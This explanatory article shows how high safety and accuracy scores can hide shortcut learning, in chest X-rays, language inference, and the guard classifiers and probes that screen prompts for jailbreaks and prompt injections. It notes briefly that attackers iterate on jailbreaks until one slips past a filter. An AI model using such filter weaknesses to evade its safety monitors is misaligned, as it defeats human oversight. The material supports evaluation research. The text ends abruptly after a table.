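# How headline safety metrics can certify a model that learned the wrong concept

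## What a safety score measures and what it leaves open

A headline metric is a single number, such as accuracy, that summarises how well a machine-learning model performs or how safe it is. Makers of diagnostic software quote these numbers to hospitals, and AI companies publish them when they release a chatbot. A model can get a very high score, correctly calculated, and still have learned something other than what its makers intended. For example, a model meant to detect pneumonia may have learned to recognise which hospital took the X-ray instead. Researchers have documented this problem in medical imaging, in tests of language understanding, and in the filters that screen requests to language models for attacks and dangerous content.

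### How a classifier gets its score

Most of the models concerned are classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as an image or a piece of text, and returns a label, such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Nobody writes down the rule that leads from one to the other. The developer gathers examples that already carry a label, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its answers agree with the labels as well as they can. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, put this formally. The examples come from a training distribution P, which one can picture as the whole stream of cases that the same sources would supply. The procedure looks for a function f that makes the expected loss

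R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

as small as possible, where X is an input from P, Y is its label, and ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer.

A good score on the training examples proves little, since a large enough model could simply memorize them. Metrics are useful only on data the model has never seen, as Rudzicz teaches in *M13*, a module of a university machine learning course. Developers therefore set some examples aside before training, usually at random, and score the finished model on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" the field depends on. In cross-validation, developers divide the data into, say, five parts and train five times, setting a different part aside each time.

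This kind of test set is called held-in. The model has not seen the examples, but they come from the same sources as its training data, such as the same hospitals or collections of text. A good result on it is what D'Amour and colleagues call a contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from P. The contract covers only the average, so the model can still fail badly on rare cases. It no longer applies when the data stop coming from P.

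### Reading the numbers

Suppose a company tests a filter on 1,000 prompts (the texts users send to a language model), 100 of which are harmful. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Filter flags it | Filter lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless prompts | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, here (90 + 855) / 1,000, or 94.5%. A filter that never flagged anything would reach 90%, because 900 of the 1,000 prompts are harmless, so accuracy is a poor guide when one class is much more common than the other. Recall (called sensitivity in medicine) is the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches, here 90 out of 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that the filter wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%.

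Recall and the false-positive rate each use one row of the table, so the mix of harmful and harmless prompts does not affect them, but it does affect what share of the filter's alarms are false. If only 100 of every 100,000 real prompts were harmful, the same filter would catch 90 of those and flag 4,995 harmless ones, so about 98% of its alarms would be false.

Many classifiers compute a score and use a threshold to turn it into a label. Lowering the threshold tends to raise both recall and the false-positive rate. AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It equals the chance that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the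 harmful prompt ranks higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

All of these figures measure how often a model's answers match the labels or how well its ranking agrees with them. None of them takes into account how the model arrived at an answer.

### Target concept and shortcut

The target concept is the property that a model's makers want it to detect or follow, such as pneumonia or harmful intent. A shortcut is some other feature that goes with the right answer in the training data. The standard illustration is a toy experiment in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), in which Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The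 network easily sorted new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers broke the link between shape and position, because it had learned position instead of shape.

At least three rules would have worked on the original pictures: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the training data identifies shape as the intended rule, though people assume it is, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". So whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the model's intended use. Cows do tend to appear on grass, so a program that only sorts photographs of farmland may be able to rely on grass to identify them, but it fails on a cow at the beach.

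*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes a case of this fault that predates computers. The horse Clever Hans seemed to have learned to understand human language because he relied on subtle changes in the questioner's face, and he could not answer without seeing it.

### Four faults that are easy to confuse with it

A model can have a bad or untrustworthy score for reasons unrelated to learning the wrong concept. The most familiar reason is overfitting, in which the model learns peculiarities of individual training examples, so it gets those examples right but makes mistakes on new ones from the same sources. The held-in test set is meant to detect overfitting.

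When a test item has the wrong label, a model with exactly the right concept loses marks on it. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, had people check them, and found an average error rate of at least 3.3%. The remedy is to correct the labels, and in the benchmarks studied, the corrections did not change the models' relative ranking.

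Leakage, in the narrow sense, means that the training data contains test items or near-copies of them. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) defines the term more broadly, as any spurious relationship between inputs and target that arises from collecting, sampling or processing the data, which would include many shortcuts. It lists 20 papers from 17 fields that report errors affecting 329 papers in all, with leakage in every field. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) gives a clear example of narrow leakage in AI security. Its prompts came from shared templates, and after a random split 70.1% of the held-back prompts had the same first 50 characters as some training prompt. The classifier scored 100% on that split. On a different split, which kept three types of attack out of training, its accuracy was 75.5%. Fewer near-copies and unfamiliar attacks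 both contributed to the difference, so it doesn't measure the effect of leakage alone.

A score from too small a sample could be well above or below the true rate. For a rate p measured on n independent examples, the usual 95% margin is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). The 90% recall in the table comes from 100 harmful prompts, so its margin is about six points either way. With 10,000 prompts, the margin would be 0.6 points. Published safety scores can have much wider margins. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout 60% of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 54% for the earlier Mythos 5. Both figures have a margin of 14 points, so the apparent improvement may well be due to chance.

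A developer can repair all four and still have a model that learned the wrong thing. Suppose a million X-rays, with perfect labels and no duplicates, come from two hospitals, one of which treats most of the pneumonia cases. The hospital's mark on each image will predict the label equally well in the training and test sets, because a random split sends images from both hospitals to both sets. By contrast, a rule that relies on an overfitted detail, such as a speck of dust on one training image, lowers the test score because the speck does not appear in the test images. Geirhos and colleagues state that tests on data from the same distribution cannot distinguish between rules that all fit that distribution, a claim that has a short proof. Collecting more data from the same two hospitals does not help much either, since the larger sample has the same pattern.

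### Three tasks

A chest X-ray classifier takes an image and returns the probability that the patient has a condition such as pneumonia. The target concept is the disease as it appears in the lungs, but the image can also show which hospital it came from, because scanners differ and scans may include a metal token particular to one hospital. Hospitals also differ in how many of their patients are ill, so the hospital is a confounder, a variable linked to both the input and the label.

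Natural language inference is a test of language understanding in which a program reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. "A woman is playing the violin on a stage" implies that someone is making music, contradicts the statement that the stage is empty, and leaves open whether the woman is a professional. For the large datasets, paid workers typically read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each answer. If workers tend to write "nobody" or "not" when they need a contradiction, a program can guess the answer from that word alone. Researchers call such a pattern an annotation artifact.

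The third task is to recognise malicious input to a language model. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) divides such input into harmful requests, jailbreaks (which use role-play or other framing to get past a model's safety mechanisms), prompt injections (which hijack a model's instructions, often from inside an email or document it is processing) and attempts to extract hidden system information. A guard classifier is a separate model that screens a language model's inputs or outputs for these. A probe is a simple classifier that screens for them using the language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes as it reads a prompt. Fomin's main probe multiplies each activation at the end of the user's message by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability.

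Developers of these detectors usually pool public collections, such as AdvBench and WildJailbreak for malicious prompts and emails from the energy company Enron for harmless text. They usually take the test prompts from the same collections. Some collections contain only malicious or only harmless text, so any feature that identifies such a collection also predicts the label, even if it has nothing to do with an attack.

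### The score of a filter and the score of a model's behaviour

Headline safety metrics for language models come in two kinds, which measure different things. One is the score of a safety component, such as a guard classifier. This is an ordinary classifier score, so everything above applies to it. For example, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* summarises a guard model's performance by its F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The F1 score for the table above would be 76.6%. The larger version of OpenAI's model scores 82.9% on one public test set and 79.3% on another.

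The other kind of score measures how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. The model produces free text, and a grader has to decide whether each response was acceptable.

Anthropic's system card contains both. To stop Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks, a probe screens all traffic and passes whatever it flags to a second classifier, which helps decide what to block. The headline figure for this arrangement is recall, the share of harmful examples flagged, and Anthropic writes that the classifiers "fully saturate" the test, so that it has no room left to register an improvement. For behaviour, the company put single harmful requests to the model in seven languages and 16 policy areas. Without any standing instructions, 94.67% of the responses gave no help towards the harm; with the instructions that the model receives on the claude.ai website,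 the figure was 99.53%. Anthropic took both measurements with its production safeguards, such as the real-time probes, switched off. A reader who wants to know how safe the deployed product is cannot get the answer from the filter's recall or from the behaviour score alone. (The company has since upgraded both models, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).)

The score also depends on the grading rubric. Anthropic used a strict one, and many of the responses it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included procedural detail. A more lenient rubric would have given the same responses a higher score.

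A behaviour score also has a target concept, roughly "declines when helping would do harm", and a model can score well on it by a shortcut. A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests. To guard against this, developers also report how often a model refuses harmless requests, which was 0% for Fable 5.1 without instructions and 0.34% on the website. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also reports both measures and claims an improvement on each. Anthropic's harmless requests cover the same sensitive subjects as its harmful ones, so the two scores together would also expose a model that refused by topic. They could still miss a model that relied on a subtler cue, such as blunt phrasing, if the people who write harmful test requests phrase them more bluntly than real users do.

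OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Developers therefore need an argument to get from a score to a decision to deploy. Safety engineers call a complete argument of this kind a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it. The practice began formally in the British nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In a safety case, a test score is one piece of evidence, and developers have to explain its relevance as part of the argument.

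## Why a test set from the same source cannot tell two concepts apart

The proof that a held-in test cannot separate two rules that both fit its source takes only a few lines.

Let f and g be two rules for flagging prompts, such as "flag any request for something harmful" and "flag anything that contains a certain phrase". Count a wrong answer as 1 and a right one as 0, so that the expected loss becomes an error rate, and write R_P(f) for the error rate of f on the source P. Wherever f and g agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those inputs add equally to both error rates. Any difference has to come from inputs on which the rules disagree:

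|R_P(f) − R_P(g)| ≤ P(f(X) ≠ g(X))

If the rules disagree on one input in a thousand, their error rates differ by at most 0.1 percentage points. If a particular test set contains no input on which they disagree, their scores on it are identical, however large the set is. Drawing more inputs from P gives a more precise estimate of each error rate, but it does not make the rules disagree more often.

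When the rules occasionally disagree, a large enough test set will show which one matches the labels on P more closely, but that rule may well be the shortcut.

### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose a developer tests two filters on a set of prompts, half of them harmful. A stock phrase that many published jailbreaks share appears in 98% of the harmful prompts and 2% of the harmless ones. A filter that flags every prompt containing the phrase therefore scores 98%. A filter that judges whether the request itself is harmful classifies 95% of both harmful and harmless prompts correctly, so it scores three points lower.

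Suppose also that the two rules make their mistakes independently within the harmful prompts and within the harmless ones. They then disagree on 6.8% of the test prompts, and the cue rule is right in 72% of those cases. Increasing the test from 1,000 prompts to a million would narrow the margin on the cue rule's score from about 0.9 points either way to 0.03, which would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

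In use, 1% of prompts are harmful, and the cue appears in 50% of the harmful ones and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 prompts, 1,000 are harmful:

| | Cue rule | Harm rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the test set | 98% | 95% |
| Harmful prompts caught in use | 500 of 1,000 | 950 of 1,000 |
| Harmless prompts flagged in use | 9,900 of 99,000 | 4,950 of 99,000 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 4.8% | 16.1% |
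| Accuracy in use | 89.6% | 95% |

Harmful prompts were rarer in the real traffic than in the test, and the cue phrase was no longer associated with harm. If only the first of these had changed, the cue rule would have caught 980 harmful prompts and flagged 1,980 harmless ones. About a third of its alarms would have been right, and it would still have beaten the harm rule. The share of the harm rule's own alarms that were right fell from 95% to 16% only because harmful prompts became rare, so a high rate of false alarms doesn't by itself show that a filter learned the wrong concept. The cue rule's recall fell from 98% to 50% because of the second change.

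### How far the error can move

Theorists have tried to limit how much worse a model can do when the data change. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trace this work to a bound by Ben-David and colleagues. If Q is the distribution of inputs in use, the bound reads:

R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ + λ

The first term on the right is the error on the original source. The second, Δ, is the largest difference between how often two rules disagree on P and how often they disagree on Q, taken over every pair of rules the model could have learned. It is half of what *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) and other papers call the HΔH divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the errors on P and Q that any single rule could achieve.

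In the example, if the cue rule and the harm rule are the only candidates, their disagreement rises from 6.8% of prompts in the test to 14.4% in use, so Δ is 7.6 points. The harm rule has the lowest total error, 5% in the test plus 5% in use, so λ is 10 points. The cue rule's error in use can therefore be at most 2 + 7.6 + 10, or 19.6%, and its actual error is 10.4%.

A developer can estimate the first term from a held-in test and Δ from unlabelled prompts collected in use, but estimating λ requires labels from use, which the developer hoped to avoid needing. A real neural network could also have learned any of a vast number of rules. Some pair of those rules may disagree far more on Q than on P, in which case the bound allows almost any error. The bound also limits only the average error, so if 1% of prompts are harmful, a filter could miss all of them and still stay well under 19.6%.

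### Why training tends to pick the cue

In the example, a training procedure that settles on the cue has not malfunctioned. Suppose a model can detect both signals and they conflict, with the phrase appearing in a request that seems harmless. In the test set's distribution, the phrase multiplies the odds of harm by 49 (98% against 2%) and the harmless reading divides them by 19 (95% against 5%), leaving odds of about 2.6 to 1 in favour of harm. When the phrase is absent but the request seems harmful, the odds favour harmlessness by the same ratio. A model therefore makes the fewest errors by always following the cue and ignoring what is being requested. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, in which the best achievable score on the training source requires the shortcut.

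*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows the pattern in a simulation with a trained model. A rule that used only an object's shape was right about 85% of the time. The simulation added a colour that matched the label with probability p in training and 1 − p in the test. At p = 0.98, a model trained in the ordinary way was nearly 99% accurate on the training data and 14% accurate on the test, while the shape rule stayed near 85% on both. Most changes a deployed model would meet are milder than a complete reversal of the cue, so the 14% is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

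Training can favour the cue even when the target concept predicts the label at least as well. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each determined the label completely but differed in simplicity. They defined a feature as simpler if the boundary between the two classes needed fewer straight pieces. One feature needed only one piece, while another needed several because its classes alternated in bands. In an image version, each picture had a handwritten digit stacked on a photograph, and a zero always came with a car and a one with a truck.

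To find out which feature a trained network used, the researchers shuffled one feature at a time among the examples, which broke its link to the label. Performance dropped to chance when they shuffled the simplest feature, but did not change when they shuffled all the others instead. The networks had learned the digit and did not use the vehicle at all.

Shah and colleagues then added noise to the simple feature, so that a rule based on it could reach only about 95% accuracy, while the complex features still allowed 100%. The networks relied on the simple feature anyway. Training may therefore fail to find the target concept even when that concept predicts best. Pooling the answers of several networks did not fix the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which exposes a network to deliberately perturbed inputs.

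These datasets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the effect is as extreme elsewhere. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) explain that researchers had no general definition of a feature, so they had to build data in which the features were obvious. They supply a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much smaller than commercial models.

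*Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) lists gradient starvation among the proposed reasons that training may favour spurious cues, especially simple ones. Training changes a network in proportion to its remaining errors, so once an easy cue has brought them close to zero, little pressure remains to learn anything harder.

Which features are easy to learn depends on the network's design. In the experiment with stars and moons, the network that learned position was fully connected, so each unit received input from the whole picture. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the image, could not have learned that shortcut. But convolutional networks tend to rely on texture, and may label a cat as an elephant if the cat's outline is filled with elephant skin.

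### Equal scores, different models

In the worked example, retraining the filter would reproduce the fault, because the rule that uses the cue fits the data better. D'Amour and colleagues describe a second situation, in which both rules fit the data equally well. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models with nearly the same error on P. Which model the developer gets then depends on something arbitrary, such as the random seed (a number that sets the network's starting values and the order of its training examples).

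D'Amour and colleagues' simplest illustration is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection with transmission rate β and average duration D, cases initially grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with a ten-day illness fits the counts as well as 0.4 with a five-day illness, since both give 0.2. The researchers found pairs of values that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart. Telling such pairs apart takes information from another source, such as how long patients stay infectious, rather than more careful counts of early cases.

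The same thing happens in large networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. On the standard test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, so they looked interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of those images, they averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, about 24 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard images barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

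In language models, the seed affected how much a model relied on a stereotype. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to rate how similar two sentences are, and every version's ratings correlated with human ratings at between 0.87 and 0.90. They then had each version compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentence about a man or a woman. The correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Similarly, ten copies of a classifier for diabetic eye disease differed more from one another on images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on the standard test.

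If the shortcut gives the best score, a developer who insists on the target concept has to accept a lower headline metric. In an underspecified problem, as D'Amour and colleagues point out, a better model may score just as well, but the developer needs some other test to identify it. Retraining with several seeds and comparing the copies on unusual inputs is an easy way to discover that there are different models to choose from. Agreement among the copies is weaker evidence, since they could all have learned the same shortcut, as the networks that learned the digits did.

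### Scores on old and new data often rise together

Miller and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on data from the training source usually had higher accuracy on data from other sources too. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on the first kind of data against its accuracy on the second. After a rescaling that stretches out accuracies near 0% and 100%, the points usually fell close to a straight line with a positive slope. If models often earned their scores through cues that fail elsewhere, we would expect higher accuracy on the old data to sometimes go with lower accuracy on new data.

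The fit was tight in most cases. R², the share of the variation that a line accounts for, was 0.997 for 1,060 models that recognize everyday objects, tested on a re-collected test set. It was 0.984 for satellite images from later years. For wildlife photographs from new camera locations, it was 0.881 among models with prior training on other images, but 0.536 among those trained from scratch. Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of data moved it along the same line.

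This is good evidence that a held-in score helps in choosing between models, at least under these changes of data. But accuracy on the new data was often well below accuracy on the old, so the score itself does not carry over. The evidence is also consistent with the proof above, which concerns what a held-in score can guarantee rather than what usually happens.

Miller and colleagues also report exceptions. In the most serious one, models had to detect tumour tissue in slides from different hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on the old data scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at a new hospital.

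Their theory treats the two classes as two clouds of points in a high-dimensional space, and the change of data as a shift in a random direction. Such a shift rarely lines up with the particular features a model relies on, so all models lose accuracy in step. This pattern can break if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. People who try variations on a jailbreak until one gets past a filter come close to doing this, so the results on satellite images are weak support for trusting a filter's score.

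Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (2025), object that most of the benchmarks could not have revealed the problem. A change of data exposes a shortcut only if it alters the link between the shortcut and the label enough to hurt performance. The cow classifier that relies on grass will still do well on photographs from a new country if the cows there also stand on grass. The researchers derive the conditions a change has to meet, show that the straight line disappears when it meets them, and report that most leading datasets still show the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) says the audit drew on two popular collections of benchmarks, DomainBed and WILDS, and gives the researchers' advice to prefer datasets without the line when testing for shortcuts.

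The objection shows that scores rising together on the usual benchmarks doesn't establish that harmful shortcuts are rare, but it doesn't show that they are common either. To show that, we would need to know how often the link between a cue and the label breaks in real use, which we can't learn by classifying benchmarks.

A later paper by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, comes closer. The researchers trained 1,800 models to tell normal chest X-rays from abnormal ones and tested them on about 71,000 images from a hospital system outside the training data. Across the models, accuracy on the old and new data had a correlation of +0.86. The researchers then used an algorithm to search for a subset of the new images on which the correlation was as low as possible. On 55,000 images, about three-quarters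 of the new data, it was −0.60, so models that did better on the old data tended to do worse on these images.

An algorithm that searches for a negative correlation will tend to find one, so the controls matter. The researchers chose the images using one group of models and measured the correlation on another. Random subsets kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong showed only a weak one, which suggests that the selected images weren't simply difficult or mislabelled. The subset with the reversed correlation made up about half of a dataset of toxic comments, but 6% of one that tests object recognition across artistic styles. In an earlier version of the abstract, the researchers wrote that the positive correlation is "often" an artifact of averaging, but they changed this to "can be" in the published version.

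Noisy labels can have a similar effect. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that mislabelled training data, combined with features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation between accuracy on old data and accuracy on new data negative.

### What a larger sample can cure

Sample size sets a separate limit. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change one's mind when testers put n harmful prompts to a model and get no harmful output. Kaur compares two hypotheses, that the model's harm rate is p and that it is half of p. If the prompts are independent, the likelihood ratio is

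Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ

This ratio is the probability of a clean result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower rate. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and a ratio near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate.

With 520 prompts, the size of the public test set AdvBench, and p = 1%, the ratio is about 0.07. Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely should now give the higher one a probability of about 7%. At p = 0.1%, the ratio is 0.77, and that probability should fall only from 50% to about 44%. Kaur uses "evidential ceiling" for the most that a result can shift belief under a fixed testing budget. A clean result has a low ceiling for rare harms because a model with the higher rate would probably have passed too.

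More prompts can provide stronger evidence, but cutting the odds of the higher rate tenfold takes 458 independent prompts when that rate is 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. If prompts come in families of ten from shared templates, with a correlation of 0.1 between responses within a family, 520 of them provide only about as much evidence as 274 independent ones. Skilled testers can also do better than a fixed list. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign like this provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate.

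Kaur shows that a clean test result places no upper limit on harm in use unless we assume something about how the test prompts relate to real ones, because all the harm could come from kinds of prompts that users send constantly but the test almost never includes. Measured by word overlap, prompts in two public test sets had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to real user queries. Those queries came from ordinary use, so real attacks may be closer to the test prompts.

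The worked example shows the two limits side by side. Suppose that every harmful prompt in a test set contains the cue. One model refuses anything with the cue, and another refuses anything harmful. Both are certain to produce a clean result, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1:

| Hypotheses compared | 520 prompts | 5,200 prompts | 52,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm rate of 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
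| Harm rate of 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 | 0.07 | almost 0 |
| Refuses the cue or refuses harm | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In use, where half of the harmful prompts lack the cue, the first model would answer that half. Ten harmful prompts without the cue would have been enough to tell the models apart, because the first would have answered all ten and the other none.

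## Tests that hide part of the input

A tester can write prompts that lack a cue only if someone has already identified the cue, and usually nobody has. A partial-input baseline avoids this problem by removing something the task requires and measuring how much of the score remains. If a program can predict whether two sentences contradict each other from only one of them, something in the data reveals the answer, even if nobody yet knows what.

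*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the procedure in four steps. The tester chooses which part of the input to keep, cuts every training and test example down to that part, trains a new model from scratch on the reduced examples, and scores it on the reduced test set. Testers usually compare the score with the majority baseline, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Some testers instead hide part of the input from a finished model without retraining it. This takes less compute and measures how that particular model behaves, but on a kind of input that may not have appeared in its training data.

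### Judging an inference from one sentence

Two groups independently tried this on natural language inference in 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained an off-the-shelf text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier treats a sentence as a collection of words and word pairs. On SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 sentence pairs based on photo captions, it chose the correct label out of three 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of writing, it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with a baseline of about 35%.

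Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a neural network on the hypotheses alone. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the majority baseline on six of the ten datasets they tried. On one of the six, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models that read both sentences. This was partly because that dataset included hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which can be judged from general knowledge. A high partial-input score can therefore mean that some questions can be answered without the missing part.

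The clues in SNLI were less legitimate. Poliak and colleagues found that all 52 hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 containing "sleeping". The captions mostly describe people doing things, so a worker who needed a contradiction could nearly always write that the person was asleep. Gururangan and colleagues found that "outdoors" and "instrument" pointed to entailment, and "tall" and "because" to the neutral label.

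They traced some of these habits to the workers' instructions, which included one worked example with the premise that two dogs are running through a field. The entailed hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors", the neutral one said puppies were running "to catch a stick", and the contradiction put the pets on a couch. Workers seem to have copied this method. They replaced a dog with an animal and a beach with the outdoors, dropped exact numbers, and added a purpose when they needed something that might or might not be true. Each sentence written this way could be correct for its premise. The flaw is in the distribution of the examples, so people who inspect them one at a time don't find it, as Feng and colleagues point out.

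Gururangan and colleagues then asked how much full models, which read both sentences, relied on these clues. They called a test item easy if their hypothesis-only classifier got it right and hard if it did not. The best of three full models scored 86.5% on the whole SNLI test set, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. The researchers concluded that such models rely heavily on the clues.

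The numbers don't fully support that conclusion. The hard items are by definition the ones the hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, so a model that followed exactly the same rule would score zero on them. The full model scored 72.7%, so it was doing something else on most of them, such as using the premise or other clues. Hard items probably also include more than their share of wrong labels and odd sentences, which would lower any model's score.

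Deleting the easy items from the training data can replace one clue with another. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses and becomes a clue to those labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such clues across the labels.

Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, gave three models the SNLI workers' instructions and trained classifiers on the resulting hypotheses alone. The classifiers scored 96% on text by GPT-4, 91% on text by Llama 2 and 86% on text by Mistral, compared with 72% on human-written hypotheses. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 of its roughly 45,000 contradictions.

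Bad labels do not explain this, because in samples of 300 pairs, Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of the human workers'. A classifier trained on the human hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses and 72% on new human ones, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to contain some of the same patterns more consistently than the workers' do. The models date from 2023, and nobody filtered their output. Still, a developer who uses a language model to write both the harmful and the harmless prompts for a guard classifier runs the same risk, which a word-count baseline can help detect.

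### Scans with the diagnosis covered

With images, the tester can cover the region a doctor would examine. Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) did this with 93,203 chest X-rays in *Mask of Truth*. They trained separate networks on five versions of the images: the whole X-ray, the X-ray with the lungs blacked out along their outline, the X-ray with a rectangle covering the lungs, and two versions that kept only the lungs. The rectangle hides the shape of the lungs, which a blacked-out outline still reveals.

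For effusion (fluid around the lungs), every network reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.93 on images masked the same way as its training images. For pneumonia, the network trained with a rectangle over the lungs still reached 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's birth year, sex and the angle of the X-ray reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so those three facts account for only part of the result. For all five conditions in the study, networks trained on whole X-rays did better on images without lungs than on images of the lungs alone.

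Some legitimate evidence remains outside the lungs. An enlarged heart is still partly visible, for example, and fluid may show at the edge of the mask. To see how much a doctor could use, Sourget and colleagues gave masked images to a radiology resident, who found 2 of the 35 conditions present in the images without lungs, one of them an enlarged heart. A single reader with no patient history is weak evidence, but the gap between 2 in 35 and an AUC of 0.74 or more is hard to explain by ordinary diagnosis.

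The second half of the study used 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, some from patients with glaucoma. Doctors diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, and in particular from the size of the pale cup in its centre relative to the whole disc. This time the masking tests raised no concern, because the results were what one would expect of networks that had learned the right thing. With the disc covered, the AUC was 0.58 or 0.44, depending on the mask, which is close to guessing. It was 0.68 for whole photographs and 0.78 for the disc alone.

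Sourget and colleagues then tested the effect of disc size, which does not indicate glaucoma by itself. They took the network trained on the disc alone and slightly enlarged the visible window in the glaucoma photographs, leaving the healthy ones unchanged. Even the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0, so the network was evidently treating a larger window as a sign of disease. Because the researchers had made window size a perfect clue, we can't tell from this result how much of the original 0.78 came from size. But it does show why the masks had missed the problem, since covering a region can reveal that a model uses something outside that region, but not that it uses the wrong feature inside.

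### Medical questions without the image

Newer models answer written questions about an image, so a tester can withhold the image, the question or both. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does all three with 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets, including the image challenges of two leading medical journals. The middle column below gives the average accuracy of 13 configurations of openly available models, and the last column gives results for a filtered subset.

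| What the model received | All 7,706 questions | Filtered subset of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% | 26.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% | 5.2% |
| Image and options | 43.8% | 28.5% |
| Options only | 29.7% | 12.3% |

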